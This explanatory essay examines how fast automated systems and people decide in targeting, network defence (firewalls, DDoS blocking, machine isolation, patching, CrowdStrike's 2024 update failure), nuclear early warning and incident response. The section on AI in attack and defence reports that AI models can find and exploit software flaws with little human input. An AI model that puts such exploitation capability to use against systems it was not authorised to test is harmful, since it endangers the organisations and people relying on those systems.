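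Some recent military writers accept that AI will speed up targeting and ask what people should still decide. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the force that carried it out, and no fixed rule can settle such questions in advance. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay human. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, December 2026), M.L.R. Smith similarly warns against confusing fast analysis with judgement. NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August.

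The case for deciding quickly is strongest when there is little time to hit the target, as with an incoming missile or a mobile launcher, and much weaker for buildings. The review need not be rushed even when a commander wants to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out, because staff can check each building's use days beforehand and look again shortly before the attack. The school in Minab, for example, had been visible in satellite images for years.

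## Automated network defence

Organisations defend their computer networks in layers. Software can drop known bad traffic almost instantly, start blocking a flood of traffic within seconds and cut off a suspect machine in a minute or two, all without human approval. The slowest layer is patching, or installing corrected versions of faulty software, which usually takes weeks and still depends on people.

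### Four layers

A filter, such as a firewall, is the simplest layer. It compares each incoming packet of data with a list of forbidden addresses and known attack patterns, and drops any packet that matches. This takes far less than a second. People choose the rules beforehand and never see most of the packets.

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines together send a target more traffic than it can handle, is harder to recognise because each packet may look harmless on its own. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* explains how the company's software samples traffic and looks for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it creates a description of the attack narrow enough to spare ordinary visitors, then blocks matching traffic. Blocking starts immediately for some kinds of attack and within about three seconds on average for others. Until then, the network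 needs enough spare capacity to handle the attack traffic.

Automated defences block network floods without human approval, and most floods end before an analyst could see the alert. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-level floods in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2026). An earlier Cloudflare report (2026) mentions record-breaking floods that lasted only 35 seconds, although disruption from even a short attack can take hours or days to clear.

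Isolation contains an intruder who has already got in. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where its security software detected malicious code running on one computer. The software spent 102 seconds comparing alerts and choosing a response, and another 26 seconds cutting the machine off from the network. No one at QNET had to approve this. Microsoft sets the threshold for isolation so that 99% of the machines it isolates are compromised. If the intruder is working through a stolen account, blocking the account may be enough.

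The total of 128 seconds is measured from the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the malicious file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, and isolation finished just before 09:25:30. The response took between three and a half and 55 minutes from when the user opened the file.

After a software maker releases a fix for a flaw, staff have to find the affected machines, test the fix and choose a time to install it. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch a flaw fully has risen from 32 to 43 days. Forty-three days is more than a million times as long as Cloudflare's three seconds. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier.

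In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws sooner and let them put off the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: the flaw affects a publicly exposed system, attackers are already using it, they can automate the attack, and it lets them take control. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must comply with the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, but Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

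Patching within three days may still be too slow. For flaws with published, working attack code, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available (Kutscher, 2026). Patching cannot stop those first attacks, but it can stop later ones. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards.

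### The race against breakout

An intruder who controls one machine usually wants to reach others, for example to encrypt a whole company's files and demand a ransom. Breakout time is the time from the intruder's first access to the network until the move to a second machine. To confine the damage to one machine, the defender has to satisfy this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to contain < breakout time

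In 2025, criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to break out, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes.

The table compares both figures with four response times. The first is an older industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate and 60 to remediate, according to Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026). Two others come from the banks described earlier.

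| Response | Time | Against 29 minutes | Against 27 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older industry target | 71 minutes | Too slow | Too slow |
| Indonesian bank, analysts using all the time allowed | 30 minutes, before containment | Too slow | Too slow |
| Australian bank, automatic | 5 minutes | In time | Too slow |
| Microsoft's isolation at QNET | 128 seconds from the first alert | In time, if the alert comes early | Too slow |

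If software raises the alarm after one minute and needs 26 seconds to isolate a machine, the average breakout time of 29 minutes leaves an analyst more than 27 minutes to decide. That is plenty for someone at a desk, but not for someone who has to be woken up and log in. If breakout times are skewed like drivers' takeover times, more than half are shorter than the average, and a defender who always took 29 minutes would be too late in those cases.

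In the fastest case, a person could not respond in time. Isolation alone would take 26 of the 27 seconds, leaving the software one second to detect the intrusion and choose a response. A defender can't plan on that and has to keep the intruder out or slow the breakout. Kutscher recommends strictly limiting access to the systems that manage other machines and keeping backups outside the company's main login system. This resembles Boyd's advice to lengthen the adversary's time as well as shorten one's own.

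A defender who contains an intruder before breakout can still lose data. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of first access. Containing that intruder after 20 minutes would have been faster than the average breakout time but too late to prevent the theft.

### Hand-offs, and what the case files leave out

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant measures the time between the break-in and the hand-off. According to Kutscher, the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is mainly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so it doesn't need to look for a buyer afterwards.

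The second group may not act until well after a 22-second hand-off. In one case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. A defender who treated the initial infection as urgent could have used that time. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

All these figures come from companies that sell network defence, and they cover only the intrusions those companies saw. They leave out break-ins that nobody noticed and many at organisations that use other suppliers or none. An intruder stopped on the first machine has no breakout time and so isn't counted in the average. Since slow intruders are easier to stop, this probably makes the average shorter. CrowdStrike's average also leaves out state spies, who often prefer to stay hidden for months.

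CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard in its annual threat-hunting report, but now includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026). Comparisons of the report's totals across years are therefore unreliable.

### The faulty update of July 2024

Fast defences can also spread mistakes quickly. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update to its security program, Falcon, that was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques but crashed Windows computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the update was live.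 These were under 1% of all Windows devices but included machines at hospitals and airlines.

Withdrawing the update protected only computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again each time they restarted, often before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines running Falcon and online was about 99% of its level before the update. Recovery to that point took up to ten or eleven days, about 200 times as long as the update was live.

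The problem occurred because the update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. An automatic check had also assumed there would be 21, so it passed the update. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it.

CrowdStrike released full new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It had not staged the smaller updates, which were meant to keep pace with attackers. It now stages these too, and allows time to look for problems before each wider release. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and then waited an hour, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Staging makes most customers wait longer for protection, but an hour's delay seems a small drawback for an update that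 only collected data.

### Why reversible actions come first

The case for letting software act alone depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *L* the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is then worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If alarms are right 99% of the time, automation is worthwhile as long as the harm from acting on a false alarm, *C*, is less than 99 times the loss avoided by acting on a real one. If alarms are right only half the time, *C* must be less than that loss. Making an action reversible lowers *C*. Isolating the wrong laptop may lose someone an hour's work, whereas wiping it may destroy files for good. Defenders can therefore automate isolation even when their detection software is too unreliable to automate more drastic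 actions.

Cloudflare's blocking rules expire soon after an attack ends, and Cloudflare may give a suspicious visitor a test instead of blocking them. Microsoft's isolation ends automatically after a set time, and staff can release machines or accounts sooner through the Action center. So far Microsoft isolates only workstations automatically. That seems prudent, since cutting off a machine that runs medical equipment could do harm that reconnecting it would not undo.

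Reversal also needs a working connection. An isolated machine stays connected to Microsoft's security service, which can then release it. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed had often lost their connection, so CrowdStrike could not repair them remotely, even though it withdrew the file from its servers in 78 minutes.

### Setting limits beforehand

If software has to act before a person can approve its actions, it is unclear who should answer for them. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, call this problem the governance latency gap. It arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people and procedures can judge, authorise and account for its actions. Their main example is an electricity grid, where software may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading,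 but approval takes minutes or longer.

They argue that accountability should move from approving each action to setting limits beforehand. The operator would write down which actions the software may take, which equipment it may never touch, how long an action may last unless a person renews it, and what happens if sensors fail. For example, the software might be allowed to block traffic but not to change the relays that protect the grid. It would also have to call on a person under a rule like this:

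escalate if time > *T*, or confidence < *C*, or risk > *R*, or effect on others > *X*

The operator sets the four thresholds in advance. Once the software crosses one, it must request permission or switch to a more restricted mode. Only switching modes is useful in an emergency lasting milliseconds. Protected logs would let outsiders reconstruct what happened and check it against the thresholds.

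An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief supports the same shift. Approval that is only a formality, already a worry in targeting, also slows the defender. The article compares such approval with a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government systems through American "digital escorts", who entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. On this view, responsibility falls mainly on the people who built and tested the system and those who decided what it could do.

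Limits set in advance cannot cover every case. CrowdStrike's automatic check was one such limit, and it failed because the people who designed it had made the same wrong assumption as the people who wrote the update. Thresholds for confidence and risk can also fail, because they rely on the system's own estimates. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, as the Patriot computer did when it classified a Tornado aircraft as a missile, the threshold will not trigger a human review.

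Some limits can be set with much less foresight. Allowing an update to reach only 1% of machines in its first hour reduces the damage whatever the fault is, and so does making every block expire after ten minutes. Such caps are probably the most dependable part of the proposal. They also restrain the software when it is right, so someone has to decide how much protection to give up for them and can reasonably be held to account for that choice.

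Yazdinejad and colleagues acknowledge that defence systems that choose responses without human approval are still largely conceptual. Most systems in critical infrastructure follow preset rules under human oversight. But software already chooses among responses on ordinary office computers, as in the QNET case.

### AI in attack and defence

AI has so far mostly accelerated familiar kinds of attack. CrowdStrike counted 89% more activity by attackers using AI in 2025 than in 2024. But Mandiant does not regard that year's breaches as the direct result of AI, and Kutscher attributes the great majority to ordinary human and system failures. CrowdStrike reported in August that the rush to exploit new flaws began before the most capable AI models appeared, though it expects those models to shorten the time to exploitation further.

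Evidence from 2026 adds to the concern about patching. The Cipher Brief notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. It also cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation. That average fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of one minute by 2028, but this is a long extrapolation from a steep trend.

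Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude had identified more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Each flaw still needs a fix, which users then have to install. Verizon's 43-day median comes from data collected before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, and the delay could grow as more flaws become known unless AI also speeds up testing and installation.

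Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but can still gain a good deal from it. One likely reason for the difference is that a defender's agent that crashes a machine may cause the outage it was there to prevent, whereas an attacker's agent that does so has only wasted an attempt.

Defenders' use of AI can also make intruders harder to spot. CrowdStrike says activity by AI agents on its customers' systems now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as activity by people. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the European Union monitor AI-driven attacks in real time and invest in AI defences. Better monitoring would speed up detection, but if it also produces more false alarms, analysts will need longer to decide which alerts to act on.

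## Nuclear early warning and the launch decision

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so the United States leaves the launch decision to the president alone, even though a missile from Russia takes only about 30 minutes to arrive. Sensors, computers and staff use part of that time before the president can decide, and the launch crews need several more minutes afterwards.

The time pressure comes mainly from the option to launch under attack, which means firing land-based missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy warheads arrive. These missiles sit in fixed silos whose locations Russia knows. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off to escape. A president who is willing to lose the land-based missiles, and who trusts that orders will still get through after an attack, can wait much longer to decide.

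### From launch to impact

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, estimated how long each step of the launch decision would take. The two main military commands involved are NORAD, which is run jointly by the United States and Canada and warns of attacks on North America, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces.

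| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
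| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

US submarines would start firing at 35 to 40 minutes, and the first US warheads would reach Russia at 50 to 60 minutes. Bombers based in the United States would need 8 to 12 hours.

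The president has about seven minutes to deliberate, roughly a quarter of the time before the first explosion. The briefing beforehand lasts up to a minute, enough for about 180 words read aloud at an average speed. It has to cover the threat, the options, the likely civilian deaths in Russia and a recommendation. Blair notes that some advisers fail to join the call in time, and that those who do join speak only if the president asks for their views.

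Radar confirmation comes only after the briefing. If it comes at minute 10, the president has seven minutes left to decide, but only two if it comes at minute 15. If the president decides at minute 17, the last US missile leaves its silo just as the first Russian warheads arrive. A decision three minutes later would leave about three-fifths of the missiles in their silos when the warheads arrive, assuming evenly spaced launches.

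### Why other sources give other figures

Robert Gates, who worked at the White House in the 1970s and later ran the CIA, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, once thought he had four or five. Odom (1979) describes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. By contrast, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* that a president can take as long as necessary.

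These figures measure different things. Blair assumes that the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are hit, and does not count the call or the briefing in the seven minutes. Odom was counting the time left before a missile already in flight would hit. Chambers and colleagues mean that no rule requires a president to decide by a certain time, though waiting may remove an option.

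Distance also matters a great deal. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile on the path that needs the least energy takes approximately

flight time = √(2 × distance ÷ *g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 kilometres, roughly the distance from Islamabad to Delhi, this gives a little over six minutes, or about seven if the engine burns for a minute first. In Blair's sequence, staff would still be trying to reach the president when the warhead exploded. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres offshore would take just under 12 minutes by the same calculation, leaving a US president about two minutes after the briefing. A closer submarine might leave none.

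India and Pakistan therefore could not use the US sequence against each other even if they had the same satellites. Their leaders can rely on weapons that would survive a first strike, or start preparing if they see signs of an attack before any missile is launched. They could also use pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate or a machine advance authority to act under stated conditions. This saves time, but the leader must decide before knowing what has happened.

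### Two kinds of sensor

US procedure calls for two sensors that work on different physical principles to confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars later track the missile. Sunlight or a fire may resemble an engine in satellite data, and falling space debris may resemble a warhead on radar, but none of these would register as an attack on both sensors. If each sensor wrongly reported an attack in one case out of 100, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in one case out of 10,000.

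The Oregon alarm ended when the officer on duty at the Pentagon decided not to bring in the defence secretary, because no second radar had picked up the suspected missile. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom wrote that the White House could have connected the president at once, but only to uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made".

Checking a warning takes time, and commanders don't always want to wait. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The instruction requires warning of an attack on North America to be "unambiguous". For missiles aimed at forces in a regional war, it allows more false reports in exchange for faster warning. STRATCOM calls this second kind "assured" warning, although it is less certain than the first.

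Different standards make sense for the two kinds of warning because people use them differently, and the consequences of an error differ too. Troops lose a few minutes if they take shelter because of a false report, but they may die if they hear about a real missile too late. A false report of an attack on the United States could contribute to a nuclear war.

In practice the two systems are not fully separate, because they share satellites and some ground stations. Operators can also mistake a regional missile for a strategic one. In peacetime, operators of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidents. A site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis. Hayes worries that a regional error could spread through the wider system within minutes.

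Hayes also doubts that "unambiguous" is a realistic standard. According to the instruction, adjusting the system can change the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. The number of launches has grown too. Staff at the main satellite control centre may detect between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds of launches in a day.

### Thousands of conferences

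The best public record of how often the system had to sort out such reports is from 1980. After several false alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference call. In the first, a missile display conference, duty officers discuss a reading. If a threat seems possible, the second, a threat assessment conference, brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect US forces. The third, a missile attack conference, includes the president.

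Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, because sensors had detected something harmless or staff had moved or adjusted them. They held another 147 display conferences, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

The Oregon alarm caused one of the four conferences. Another followed a Soviet training launch from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980, when the predicted path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, once officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, according to a White House document from the National Security Archive. In both cases a sensor had detected a real object. Errors inside the US computer system caused the other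 two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980.

### November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live system at NORAD. In less than a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but neither the radars, which were working normally, nor the satellites had detected any. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

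Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. The data had run for three minutes. The two figures may be for different assessments.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their readiness. Brown had a reason to reassure Carter, but he was reporting privately, and Carter could check what he said.

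The alarm lasted minutes, but the diplomatic dispute it caused lasted 35 days. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter through the Soviet ambassador on 14 November, five days after the alarm. American officials argued over the wording of a reply and delivered it on 4 December, and a further Soviet note followed on 19 December. The technical investigation took even longer. In March 1980, after four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980).

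### June 1980

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was less convincing but lasted longer. The timings below are measured from the first false display and come from Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), and a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive).

| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
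| Under 2 | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judged the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon moved up to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
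| 32 | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes, long before the alarm ended, that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed. The duty officer called the higher-level conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but calling it also set off the procedures that sent the Pacific Command's aircraft into the air.

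The whole episode lasted slightly longer than a Russian missile's flight, so in a real attack the president would have had to decide before such a process ended.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and stayed normal, and staff there couldn't see what they were sending. The same fault had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May. It returned on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and SAC crews started their engines again.

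The two-sensor rule is meant to catch a sensor's mistake, but in June it helped catch an error that arose after the sensors' data had been analysed. Officers could detect the error because SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from some of the sensors. If all the data had passed through NORAD's communications computer, having two kinds of sensor would have given less protection. NORAD later removed the missile counts from its test messages and added a screen showing what it sent out. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the incident, they normally had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first.

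Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, and called it prudent to start the bombers' engines. The GAO, the auditing office of Congress, said in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views are less opposed than they seem, because a president was still several steps away from a launch decision, but crews had prepared nuclear bombers for take-off because of a faulty chip. Starting engines is reversible, like isolating a computer, but it might alarm an adversary who was watching.

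On one of these two nights, Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to wake the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June, when the chip was inserting twos, but the figure of 250 does not.

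The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983. Its new satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. Like the American officers in June 1980, Petrov compared the report with what he expected a real attack to look like. An alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have been harder to dismiss on those grounds.

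### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Officers who doubt an alarm are usually right, because attacks are so much rarer than errors. Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the chance of a real attack during those 18 months was one in a thousand, and that an attack would have caused one more event like the 147 possible threats. For any one of these events,

chance that it is real ≈ 0.001 ÷ 147 ≈ 0.000007

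or about seven in a million.

Suppose a severe crisis raises the chance of attack in the coming week to 10%. At the old rate, roughly 1.9 false events would also occur that week. The chance that a given event is real is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9), or 5%, which is more than 7,000 times the earlier figure.

A second sensor changes both figures. The table assumes that it confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false event in 1,000.

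| | Ordinary period | Crisis week |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of attack | 0.1% in 18 months | 10% in a week |
| Chance that one event is real | 0.0007% | 5% |
| Chance after a second sensor confirms it | 0.7% | 98% |

The same two readings would almost certainly mean a false alarm in ordinary times and a real attack in the crisis. Chambers and colleagues say that US officers do consider the international situation when judging a warning. That is sound reasoning, but in a crisis it weakens one of the main protections against false alarms. Even in the table's crisis week, about one in 50 confirmed alarms would be false.

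The example is simplified. It treats all ambiguous events alike, although a screen full of missiles is stronger evidence than a single faint track. Crises also bring more exercises and test launches, which would raise the number of false events. And an enemy hoping for surprise might attack when nobody expects it.

### Buying time for the president

In 2018, Congress ordered a study of how to give the president more time to decide. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, interviewed 33 experts and tried out ideas in two tabletop exercises. Its report, by Chambers and colleagues, describes four ways to relieve the pressure:

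- **Gain more time**, for example by noticing signs of an attack before any launch.
- **Use the available time better**, by training advisers and giving the president clearer information.
- **Reduce the need to decide quickly**, by making nuclear forces and their communications harder to destroy, or by developing non-nuclear weapons that could do some of the same jobs.
- **Give up prompt launch** in some or all circumstances.

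IDA recommended measures of the first three kinds and rejected the fourth. It argued that Russia would be less tempted to attack if it could not count on destroying the US land-based missiles in their silos. A US president might also want to use nuclear weapons quickly for other reasons, such as destroying an enemy's remaining missiles before it fired them. IDA thought the most likely reason for a president to act promptly was an enemy's use of a nuclear weapon in a regional war, where the decision might take hours or days. It thought the least likely was an all-out attack on US forces, which would leave only minutes.

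IDA also worried that a president might wait for certainty and lose the chance to prevent further strikes. It thought an accidental mass launch was extremely unlikely, because staff had identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision.

Critics find that record less reassuring. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that errors are not rare and that one could someday coincide with a decision that has to be made in minutes. None of the US alarms described here happened during a direct military confrontation. US satellites can also detect nuclear explosions, so if the United States dropped launch under attack, a president could wait for that evidence to determine whether an attack was real. That would remove the danger of launching because of a false alarm.

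The case for firing the land-based missiles early depends heavily on what would survive a Russian first strike. IDA itself says that US submarines on patrol are very hard to destroy, so the United States would almost certainly still be able to retaliate. This weakens the case for firing early, because Russia should already expect severe retaliation. It is harder to know whether the president, or a successor, could still send orders. A president who doubts that may feel pressure to act quickly even if every submarine is safe. Making communications survivable would therefore relieve pressure whether or not the United States keeps the option of launching early, so both sides of the argument have reason to support it.

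The Soviet Union tried to solve the same problem with a system called Perimeter. According to the National Security Archive, if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leaders was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to other missiles. Such a system may allow leaders to wait, since they know that retaliation doesn't depend on their survival. But it also makes the decision to retaliate depend on a handful of people and a set of automatic conditions.

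### How AI could change the window

Nuclear warning has used automation for decades. A 1980 Pentagon memo published by the National Security Archive says that short flight times make a "semi automated" warning system necessary, with people as a safeguard. AI could do more of this work, such as separating launches from background heat, combining reports and preparing the president's briefing.

In Blair's timeline, eight minutes pass between satellite detection and the start of the briefing. If AI cut this to four, the president could deliberate for 11 minutes instead of seven. But the radars would still not confirm the attack until between minutes 10 and 15, because the missiles have to come into their view first. The extra four minutes would all come before confirmation, so they would help the president think through the options and reach advisers but would not provide better evidence that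 the attack was real.

AI could save far more time before a launch. Software could watch continuously for signs such as submarines leaving port or mobile launchers dispersing, which might give hours or days of notice. IDA says that attention across the US government to the routine behaviour of foreign nuclear forces has declined since the Cold War, so this monitoring could probably be improved. The base-rate problem applies here too, because searching for more kinds of warning sign will produce more false ones. If a government responds to a false sign by raising its own readiness, its rival may see that as a sign of attack.

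AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. If it made submarines or mobile missiles easier to find, their owners could no longer be sure of retaliating after an attack and would have more reason to fire early. This could outweigh the several minutes saved in preparing a briefing, since a US president can wait mainly because the submarines are safe from attack.

An AI warning model could also make false alarms more persuasive. No one has records of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the model largely on simulations. The false data of November 1979 were a simulation, and such a model might have classified them as a real attack with high confidence. In June 1980, officers grew suspicious because the numbers made no sense. A program that combined all the inputs into one clear estimate could have hidden the inconsistencies, and a call to NORAD would have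 been less useful if nobody there could explain the estimate.

One precaution is to show officers the direct sensor readings beside any AI assessment, and to keep the two on separate computers and communication lines. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president who decides in seven minutes has to rely almost entirely on the warning system.

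## Incident response and attribution

Software can cut off a compromised computer in about two minutes, but finding out what the intruder did, repairing the damage and naming the culprit can take months. People do most of this work, and the later steps generally need agreement from more senior people.

### From alert to recovery

The table gives rough durations for a serious intrusion at a large organisation.

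| Step | What responders do | Rough duration | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Judge whether an alert is real and how urgent it is | Minutes to hours | Duty analyst |
| Scoping | Find out which machines, accounts and data the intruder reached | Days to weeks | Head of the investigation |
| Containment | Cut off those machines and accounts | Minutes for one laptop, days for a whole network | Software or an analyst for a laptop, the security chief or above for an important service |
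| Removal | Delete the intruder's tools, close the way in and replace stolen passwords | Days to weeks | Heads of security and IT |
| Recovery | Rebuild systems and restore data | Days to months | Senior managers, who choose what to restore first |
| Notification | Tell regulators, investors and customers | One to four days for a first report, weeks for a full one | Lawyers and executives |
| Attribution | Work out who did it | Weeks to years | Analysts for the finding, ministers for a public accusation |

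These steps overlap and sometimes conflict. Disconnecting the first infected machine may warn the intruder, who can then switch to a second way in that nobody has found. Responders therefore sometimes keep watching a spy until they know the full extent of the intrusion, then close every entrance at once. With a ransomware group, they need to act right away because the group may be about to encrypt the files.

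It may also be unclear who can order an important service offline. At the Australian bank that Aktaruzzaman and colleagues studied, analysts make a recommendation and the chief information security officer or someone more senior decides. At the Indonesian bank, the security chief makes the recommendation, but the decision usually goes back to the part of the business that owns the service. One interviewee there said the decision-maker was "not yet clear". The Malaysian bank leaves such decisions to a general business-continuity committee, which can take months. Consulting the business makes sense because its managers know what an outage would cost. Agreeing before an incident who has the final say would save time and still allow everyone to be consulted.

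### Dwell time

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. In the cases that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage cases, and also for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got jobs under false identities.

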